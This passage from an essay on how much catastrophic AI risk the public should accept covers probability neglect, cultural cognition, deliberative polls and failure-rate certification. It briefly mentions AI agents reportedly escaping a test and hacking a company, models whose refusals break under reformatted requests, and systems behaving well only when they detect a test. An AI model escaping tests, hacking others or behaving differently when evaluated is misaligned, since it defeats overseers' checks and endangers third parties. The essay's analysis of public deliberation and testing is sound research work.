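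Sunstein ran a second test with 83 law students at the University of Chicago, who said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some were told the risk was 1 in 1,000,000, and others 1 in 100,000. When the question mentioned cancer without describing it, the average offer was $71 for the smaller risk and $194 for the larger. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $133 and $241. Students who read the vivid description were less sensitive to probability, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even without the description, a tenfold increase in risk less than tripled the average offer.

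A study by Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste and radon, a natural radioactive gas. People saw nuclear waste as a much greater threat even when the risks were identical. Their outrage affected the perceived threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

If an AI catastrophe arouses similar feelings, the Australians who refused a 1% risk might have refused a 0.001% risk too. The public surveys described earlier can't be used to test this, because none presented different groups with different odds.

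Sunstein argues that probability neglect explains much of the gap between experts and laypeople that other writers attribute to lay rationality. But he agrees with Shrader-Frechette that people may be right to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign it a probability. A citizen who ignores an official figure of 1% because they doubt anyone knows the real probability is not neglecting probability.

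### Faulty pictures of how a hazard works

A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, including what causes a danger and what would stop it. Ann Bostrom's main example is radon, which seeps into houses from the soil. Some people believe it comes mostly from industrial or mining waste. A family who believe this and live far from any mine may never test their basement, and may vote to spend money on cleaning up mines instead. They skip the test because they don't know radon could be there, not because they have decided the risk is acceptable.

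Faulty mental models lead people to support measures that do not work. For example, many people believed that getting rid of spray cans would do a lot to prevent global warming. Correcting only part of a model can backfire, because people who learn how serious a risk is but not how to control it may just worry more.

Ignorance is also unevenly spread. In a survey published in 1993, 39% of people in the US state of Georgia had never heard of radon. The figure was 31% among white people and 60% among others, and much higher in poorer households. Officials who took people's lack of concern as a sign of what they valued would have misread poor and non-white residents most often.

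### Mistaken beliefs about AI

In 2023, researchers at Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) analysed the reasons of the 31% who disagreed. Some reasons clearly rested on faulty models of AI. About 9% of those who disagreed said that AI would remain under human control, often because they believed it could only do what someone programs it to do. One person did not see why the computer running a dangerous AI could not just be shut off. Another 5% said that AI could not do harm because it was not intelligent, conscious or independent enough, and two people thought that it would need a physical body.

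More people gave reasons that are harder to call mistakes. The most common, given by 36%, was that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more. That is partly a value judgment and partly a belief about which danger is nearer. Another 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. This may have been true of the AI systems of 2023, but the same people might answer differently now that OpenAI has reported that its agents escaped a test and hacked another company.

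These misunderstandings made people less worried about AI, so correcting them would probably lower the level of risk the public accepts. Other beliefs have less predictable effects. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, cites an American study in which people who saw ChatGPT as more sentient had more favourable attitudes to AI. Yet some of Moss and Sleegers's respondents considered AI harmless because it has no feelings.

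Using AI does not necessarily correct such beliefs. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), based on a survey of 960 people in the United States, concludes that someone can be good at using these systems but unaware of the harmful ways companies may develop them. However, the participants named a wider range of risks than earlier research had suggested they would.

If misunderstanding decided most people's judgments, those who know more about AI should accept a different level of risk from those who know less. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) found that neither how much people thought they knew about AI nor whether they used generative AI significantly predicted how much risk they would accept from AI in the legal system. This is weak evidence against the objection, because people who think they understand AI may be mistaken, and the risks of legal AI are very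 different from catastrophic risks. Earlier studies of how knowledge of AI relates to attitudes towards it have had conflicting results.

Beliefs about what a pause would do, such as whether China would go ahead anyway, matter as much as beliefs about AI itself. If respondents are only asked whether companies should pause, they have to guess what the pause would achieve. The Australian question about a ten-year delay avoided this by including how much the delay would reduce the risk.

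Ann Bostrom warns that misconceptions are not always easy to distinguish from disagreements. Her example is people who say they can feel the electric field when they walk under a power line. They are probably wrong, because such fields are seldom strong enough to feel, but their claim might look like a dispute about their experience.

With AI, the experts themselves disagree about which beliefs are misconceptions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that AI will eventually act in a way that destroys humans. Another was most worried about people who think a catastrophe is impossible. A third named the idea that people can turn off AIs that behave badly. Researchers can mark some lay beliefs as wrong, such as the belief that AI does only what someone has programmed it to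 do, but they have no agreed answer to compare with a layperson's estimate of the risk.

### Cultural cognition

People's values can also shape what they believe about the facts. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, uses the term "cultural cognition" for the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's view of how society should work. For example, people who admire business and dislike regulation tend to think industrial pollution is not very dangerous, while people who blame industry for inequality tend to think it is.

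In an experiment Kahan and colleagues published in 2017, people interpreted a small table of invented results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When it was about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped mainly those whose politics fitted the correct answer. Kahan (2016), in *Key Insight*, claims that this pattern is general, and that the people most inclined to careful reasoning are the most divided over climate change, fracking and concealed handguns.

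If this happened with AI, educating the public could make people disagree more about the facts. So far, party loyalty does not seem to divide Americans much on AI safety, since in September 2026 large majorities of both parties put it ahead of innovation. By comparison, Pew Research Center found in 2016 that 79% of liberal Democrats and 15% of conservative Republicans believed that human activity causes global warming. The comparison is rough because the AI survey measured a preference and the climate survey measured a belief.

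The parties may still come to disagree about AI risk, as they did about global warming, which was not especially divisive in the early 1990s. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that people on the left tend to want governments to oversee AI, while people on the right are more supportive of the industry regulating itself, and people who want the industry left alone have a motive to believe that AI is safe.

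### Errors to correct or values to respect?

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein argued that mental shortcuts and social pressures inflate public fears. He wrote that governments "should respond to people's values, not to their blunders", and he wanted to give more power over risk to expert officials, insulated from politics, who would compare costs and benefits.

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) replied that Sunstein had misunderstood where the public's fears come from. They contrasted his picture of the public as an "irrational weigher" of costs and benefits with their own picture of a "cultural evaluator", who judges what a risky activity means for society. They argued that Sunstein's theory could not explain why so many disputes about risk divide the public into opposing camps, or why experts disagree with each other. If a fear expresses a view of the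 good society, experts who dismiss it are overruling a value. They also suggested a possible defence of Sunstein's plan: keeping such cultural conflicts out of the law might prevent one group from using it to impose its way of life on others.

In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) answered that cultural cognition itself results from people's limited powers of reasoning. People pick up many beliefs from those around them, but a false belief does not become a value just because a whole community shares it. He thought officials could ignore people's factual errors without being undemocratic, but not their values.

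In their rejoinder, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) still denied that faulty reasoning explains cultural cognition. They treated whether the law should follow beliefs that arise from cultural cognition as a separate question, and answered "sometimes". They conceded that they had overstated their case if they seemed to want democracies to respect every such belief, however mistaken.

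Suppose a woman believes AI will probably cause a catastrophe, partly because she distrusts large companies. If she dropped her objection to AI after becoming convinced that the chance was tiny, her fear would have been an error, and Sunstein would be right to set it aside. If she kept objecting, perhaps because AI would make a few companies too powerful, she would be expressing a value that a democracy should consider. But that value concerns power, so it should enter the debate as an argument about power and should not raise anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

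So Sunstein has the stronger argument about beliefs that are plainly false. But his solution, that officials ignore errors of fact, suits AI less well than arsenic, because it works only where somebody knows the facts. Experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ several times over, so a citizen who believes one of them has not made an obvious mistake. Kahan and Slovic also hold that cultural worldviews influence experts' assessments of risk. If they are right, handing the decision to a small group of officials would replace the public's worldviews with those of the officials.

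### Do conditional questions isolate the value?

Researchers can ask people to suppose a figure, as in "If the chance of a catastrophe were 1%, would you accept it?", without deciding whose beliefs about the true chance are right. If the question also states how many lives the system would save and what waiting would achieve, Anna and Ben will agree in every case in the table. The answers also stay useful when experts revise their estimates. If the public would accept a risk of up to 0.5% in exchange for a given set of benefits and the estimate rises from 0.3% to 2%, officials know without another poll that the project has become unacceptable.

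This only works if people fully accept the figure they are asked to imagine. Suppose that Ben now believes the chance is 30%, and an interviewer asks him to imagine it is 1%. He tries, but still gives his own figure a tenth of the weight, so he responds to a risk of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. With 12 million lives to gain, his limit is 1.5%, so he refuses, and the interviewer wrongly concludes that his limit is below 1%.

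If people who privately estimate a higher risk refuse the hypothetical 1% more often, that doesn't show that they ignored the instruction to assume 1%. If values shape beliefs, cautious people will both estimate the risk as higher and accept less of it, even if they follow the instruction perfectly. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning participants to see either a high or a low expert estimate, then asking everyone the same conditional question. Since the groups' values would be the same on average, any difference between their answers would come from beliefs that the question had failed to remove.

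Giving people a probability also does not correct a faulty mental model. Someone who thinks that people can always switch AI off may picture a 1% chance of "catastrophe" as a few days without electricity. Interviewers can describe the catastrophe in detail, but they cannot state every relevant fact, such as who would receive any new medicines and whether other countries would build the system anyway. People use their own beliefs to fill in whatever the question omits.

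Conditional questions also don't prevent probability neglect. The people who offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock knew the exact odds, and so did the law students. A description vivid enough to correct people's picture of the catastrophe may even make the neglect worse. Sunstein reports that people become more concerned about an unlikely danger after discussing it, even if they mostly hear trustworthy assurances that the chance is tiny.

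Asking people about several probabilities would help to separate factual misunderstanding from values. If a person accepts a one-in-a-million chance and refuses 1%, the size of the risk matters to them, and their limit lies somewhere in between. If they refuse both, they may believe that nobody should gamble with humanity, or they may be neglecting probability or disbelieving the figures. An interviewer can then ask for their reasons, which might include a factual belief, such as that the companies always lie about safety, or a value, such as that nobody has the right to take such a risk.

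Conditional questions therefore make premise 4 considerably easier to defend for surveys, provided that interviewers state the benefits and alternatives as well as the odds. They help much less with elections and referendums, where voters act on the beliefs they hold on the day and cannot be asked to suppose that the chance is 1%. For those decisions, somebody has to correct voters' false beliefs beforehand.

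## Can information and discussion improve lay judgments?

Giving people the facts and time to discuss them before they answer is one way to keep false beliefs from deciding their answers. Publishing the facts is not enough. In 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency completed a 2,000-page, $6 million reassessment of dioxin, and scientists still disagreed about how dangerous dioxin was. *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the opening chapter of a US National Research Council committee's *Understanding Risk* (1996), discusses the case and suggests that a better estimate might not have settled the disputes either. People who oppose a waste incinerator may fear cancer from dioxin, but they also worry about the other chemicals it releases, the value of their homes and the fairness of putting it in a neighbourhood that already has several toxic sites.

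### Experts and citizens taking turns

The committee distinguished analysis, in which experts use the methods of their field to answer factual questions, from deliberation, in which people exchange views, consider evidence and try to persuade each other. Officials often assume that analysis comes before deliberation, and the argument for lay judgment also has experts estimate a risk before the public evaluates it. The committee argued in *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* that the two should alternate from the start. Citizens would help choose the questions, experts would bring back estimates, and citizens would respond with new questions or options.

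The US plan to bury radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada shows what can go wrong otherwise. Scientists did expensive studies of whether the waste would leak. But the studies did not address why the government had to bury it now, or why in a state with no nuclear power plants, which many opponents wanted to know.

A negotiation over chlorine in drinking water went better. The Environmental Protection Agency had presented the problem as a choice between germs and the cancer-causing by-products of killing them with chlorine. Some negotiators pointed out that the by-products form only when chlorine meets natural organic matter, so water suppliers could remove that matter first. The negotiators asked for evidence, and 23 experts briefed them. The data suggested that protecting rivers and reservoirs would help but not be enough. The negotiators recommended both pollution prevention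 and a limit on by-products, which nobody had expected at the beginning. They were representatives of interest groups, not ordinary citizens, but they improved the list of options as well as choosing from it.

How much AI risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives, so citizens could contribute by asking questions that experts would then have to investigate. A panel that hears about a 1% risk might ask what a five-year delay would achieve, or who would receive any new medicines AI produced.

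The committee had little proof that its approach worked. In *Deliberation*, it acknowledged that agencies had rarely reported the results of such efforts and that people who benefit from delay could exploit the process. It recommended the most extensive forms of the process only for a few important decisions.

### Ranking the dangers at an imaginary school

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed a more precise procedure and tested it. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, describe how they invented a middle school and 22 risks to the health and safety of its students. The method has five steps:

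1. Experts write a short summary of each risk in a standard format, covering such things as the expected number of deaths, the worst single accident, how well scientists understand the risk and how far people can control it.
2. Each participant reads the summaries and ranks the risks by overall judgment.
3. Each participant also ranks these features by importance. The researchers calculate what ranking of the risks this implies, and participants can see where it differs from their first one.
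4. Participants discuss the risks in small groups, and each group agrees on a ranking.
5. Each participant makes a final ranking, which can differ from the group's.

The third step helps people who form their preferences as they answer, because it shows them where their answers contradict each other and lets them decide which to change.

Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method on 218 risk managers. The average correlation between two participants' rankings rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end. Rankings by overall judgment were reasonably consistent with the calculated rankings, and participants rated their satisfaction with their group's ranking at 4.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. They agreed more about the order of the risks than about which features mattered most. Consistency and agreement were both lower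 for a set of risks the researchers call "high-variance".

The method has also worked fairly well with members of the public, not just risk managers. In 2012, 26 people in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica spent five to six hours ranking ten threats to the United States, from hurricanes to cyber-attacks. Agreement rose in all three groups, though in one of them the rise could have been due to chance. By the end, most participants were more concerned about pandemic influenza, hurricanes and earthquakes than about terrorism.

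The exception was a nuclear explosion set off by terrorists, which one group ranked first and another sixth. Participants disagreed about how likely it was. Information and discussion helped them least with this threat, for which the experts' summaries also gave the widest range of estimates. Of the ten threats, it most resembles an AI catastrophe, because it would be enormous and has never happened.

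Some of the agreement may also have come from conformity. Participants' final rankings were closer to their group's ranking than to their own initial rankings, although they reported that the discussions had encouraged different points of view.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) found that rankings produced by this method were better informed and showed less evidence of bias than those from a nationally representative American survey. People willing to spend most of a day in a workshop may already be unusually careful, so the procedure may not explain all of the difference.

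Ranking risks doesn't show how much risk is acceptable, since even the lowest on the list may be too high. For AI, participants could rank options instead. Suppose the options include waiting ten years, building a system now at a 1% risk of catastrophe, and building it now at a 0.01% risk, all with the same benefits. A group that ranks waiting between the other two would accept a maximum risk between 0.01% and 1%. Adding more levels of risk would narrow the range.

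### What the public has discussed about AI

Several recent exercises have brought members of the public together to discuss AI. Many were deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people answer questions, discuss the subject in small groups using balanced briefing materials, and then answer the same questions again.

In 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in discussions about AI chatbots that Stanford University ran for Meta. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that opinions changed substantially. At first, people who had never used a chatbot were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. After the discussions, the gaps between users and non-users had generally narrowed because both groups had moved closer to each other.

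The lab held another poll in October 2025, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The researchers compared them with 340 people in control groups to help separate the effect of deliberating from that of the news. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab organised with companies including DoorDash and Microsoft.

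A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and longer, and its members write recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 people met for four days in November 2025. They spent the first day learning about AI, then chose the issues they considered most important and wrote 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans, and support for people who have to change careers. They also wanted to limit AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. In a survey of 734 residents before the assembly, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable.

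None of these exercises focused on what probability of catastrophe society should tolerate. Companies were involved in two of them, and a company can more easily ask the public how polite a chatbot should be than whether to build the next model. The Swiss participants chose their own issues and discussed some close to catastrophic risk, but they did not name an acceptable level.

Politicians and researchers have called for more assemblies. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in June to consider how to deal with AI's effects on education, health care and the economy. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent one. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*,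 argues that assemblies are especially well suited to judging how much risk a society is prepared to bear, because this takes slow reflection about values, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed and expertise. They could still decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency.

### An evening at Harvard

A single event can change people's views about catastrophic AI risk, though not necessarily for the better. In March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. The audience also asked questions.

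*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the average from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers to the subject changed their minds most:

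| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Participants also became more confident in their estimates. But their estimates had started far above the median AI researcher's 5%, and the event moved most of those who changed their minds further from that figure. The researchers may be wrong, but participants' confidence is not evidence of who is right.

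The study has serious weaknesses. The audience was self-selected, and half of it did not complete both surveys. There was no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. The surveys did not ask how much risk would be acceptable, so the study does not show whether people's limits changed.

### A failure rate chosen in public

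If a public panel did agree on an acceptable level of risk, engineers would need a way to apply it. Levy and Perl propose a certification scheme for ordinary AI systems, in which a public authority sets a failure rate and engineers test the system against it. For automatic brakes, they borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among causes of failure, such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Each cause counts according to how often cars encounter it.

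The authority announces the limit before the tests begin, so nobody can relax it to suit the results. A system passes only if engineers can show, with a stated level of confidence, that its failure rate is below the limit. It has to pass again after any major update.

Levy and Perl call for structured public deliberation about acceptable failure rates, because AI is taking over tasks, such as emergency triage, for which no society has agreed on one. However, they do not specify how the deliberation should work, and they model it on the way experts settled on a rate for aviation. Deliberative polls would give the public a larger role.

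Even for brakes, the tests would be demanding. Levy and Perl use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how far a test result could be from the true failure rate. Suppose the limit is one failure in a billion images and the regulator wants 99% confidence. Even if the system never failed, engineers would need about 2.3 billion billion images using this formula, or about 4.6 billion if they simply counted failures. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this formula is very cautious and may lead to safe systems being rejected.

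Language models are even harder to certify. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20% after minor changes to the request's formatting. The statistical assumption behind their method often fails when the changes are typing errors. A certificate also covers only the conditions that the authority listed, which leaves out unforeseen events.

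### Extending the design to catastrophes

Engineers can't measure how often AI catastrophes happen by running repeated trials. A public limit on catastrophic AI risk would therefore have to apply to the steps that lead to a catastrophe, some of which engineers can test.

Suppose that a public panel tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that AI causes a catastrophe, and the regulator allots half of this, or 1 in 20,000, to terrorists using AI to start a pandemic. Experts estimate that 20 groups a year will try to get an AI system's help, and that 1 in 1,000 of those who get it will succeed. If s is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, the yearly risk is

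20 × s × 1/1,000 = s/50.

Keeping this below 1 in 20,000 requires that the safeguards fail in at most 1 in 400 attempts. About 1,200 test attempts without a failure would show this with 95% confidence. The testers would have to try hard to get past the safeguards, because random changes to the wording are poor evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Even then, the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones are not, because one terrorist who finds a way through can tell the others.

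The other figures come from expert judgment. If 1 in 100 groups would succeed instead of 1 in 1,000, the safeguards could fail in at most 1 in 4,000 attempts, and the test would be ten times as long.

This approach fails if an AI system behaves well only when it detects a test, because more tests would then add no assurance. Engineers would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system chooses its actions. The regulator would need a rule for when nobody has such evidence, and could ask the public whether projects should wait until developers can prove them safe. The regulator would also have to divide the panel's limit of 1 in 10,000 among all developers. If each of five companies could use the whole limit, the total risk would be about five times what the public had agreed to.

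### Who writes the briefing?

Whoever supplies the information can influence the result. The Harvard audience heard mainly from a speaker who thinks superintelligence would be fatal, and an audience that heard from someone building it might have moved the other way. Accurate information can also mislead. In *Deliberation*, the National Academies committee gave the example of charts that list risks from small to large, where the same risk can look trivial or alarming depending on the risks at either end. A chart comparing AI with lightning and nuclear war would have the same problem.

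Organisers can reduce the briefing's influence by having experts with opposing views write it together, and by publishing it, as the Stanford lab did with its materials on the Colorado law. They could also give randomly chosen groups different briefings, each of which both sides accept as fair. If the groups set similar limits, the choice of briefing would matter little. If not, a regulator could judge from the difference how far to trust any one panel. An ordinary control group gets no briefing, so it can't show how much the choice of briefing matters.

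The organisers of a discussion also choose its question, and a panel that hears only about the risk of going ahead may never consider what would be lost by waiting. Alternating between experts and citizens helps if citizens can change the questions and the experts have time to answer.

### Can forty people speak for everyone?

Small panels may not represent the public. The organisers of the Swiss assembly wrote to 7,000 people chosen at random. Of these, 734 completed a survey, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend. Among these volunteers, 49.2% had university degrees, compared with 44% of all respondents, and 6.8% placed themselves towards the right of the political scale, compared with 11.2%. The organisers chose the 40 participants by a weighted draw to correct such differences as far as they could. But weighting by age, sex, education and politics does not correct for differences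 in how worried people are about AI, which may affect who volunteers.

Small panels also give imprecise estimates of public opinion. If 24 members of a random panel of 40 would accept a certain risk, the share of the public that would agree after the same discussions could be from about 45% to 75%. A poll of 500 people with the same result would narrow this range to about 56% to 64%. Holding several separate panels would also show whether a result depended on a few persuasive members.

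A larger difficulty is that participants stop being typical as they learn. Their conclusions are evidence of what a well-informed public would think, but other people may see no reason to accept a limit they would not choose themselves. One answer is to let many more people deliberate. In 2004 the political scientists Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin proposed a "Deliberation Day", when the whole country would meet in small groups before a national election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether online discussions with an AI-assisted moderator could make wider participation more realistic. For a debate about AI risk, the moderator should not come from a company with a stake in the outcome.

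### When experts cannot agree on a number

Ziosi and colleagues note that the field of AI risk lacks a stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes quickly. Experts may therefore be unable to give a panel a single estimate of catastrophic AI risk. *Understanding Risk* suggests that deliberation could still help by showing whether people disagree because they interpret the data differently, define the problem differently or have different values.

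A panel can also choose its limit without knowing the true probability, but someone must then decide how to compare that limit with conflicting estimates. Suppose the limit is 1%, nine experts put the risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%. The project could go ahead if the limit is compared with the median estimate, 0.1%, but not if it is compared with the average, about 2.1%. How much weight to give the tenth expert depends partly on that expert's evidence, which other experts are best placed to judge. It also depends on how cautious society should be when one well-informed person thinks the risk is much higher than the others do, and a panel could decide that before learning which projects the rule would stop.
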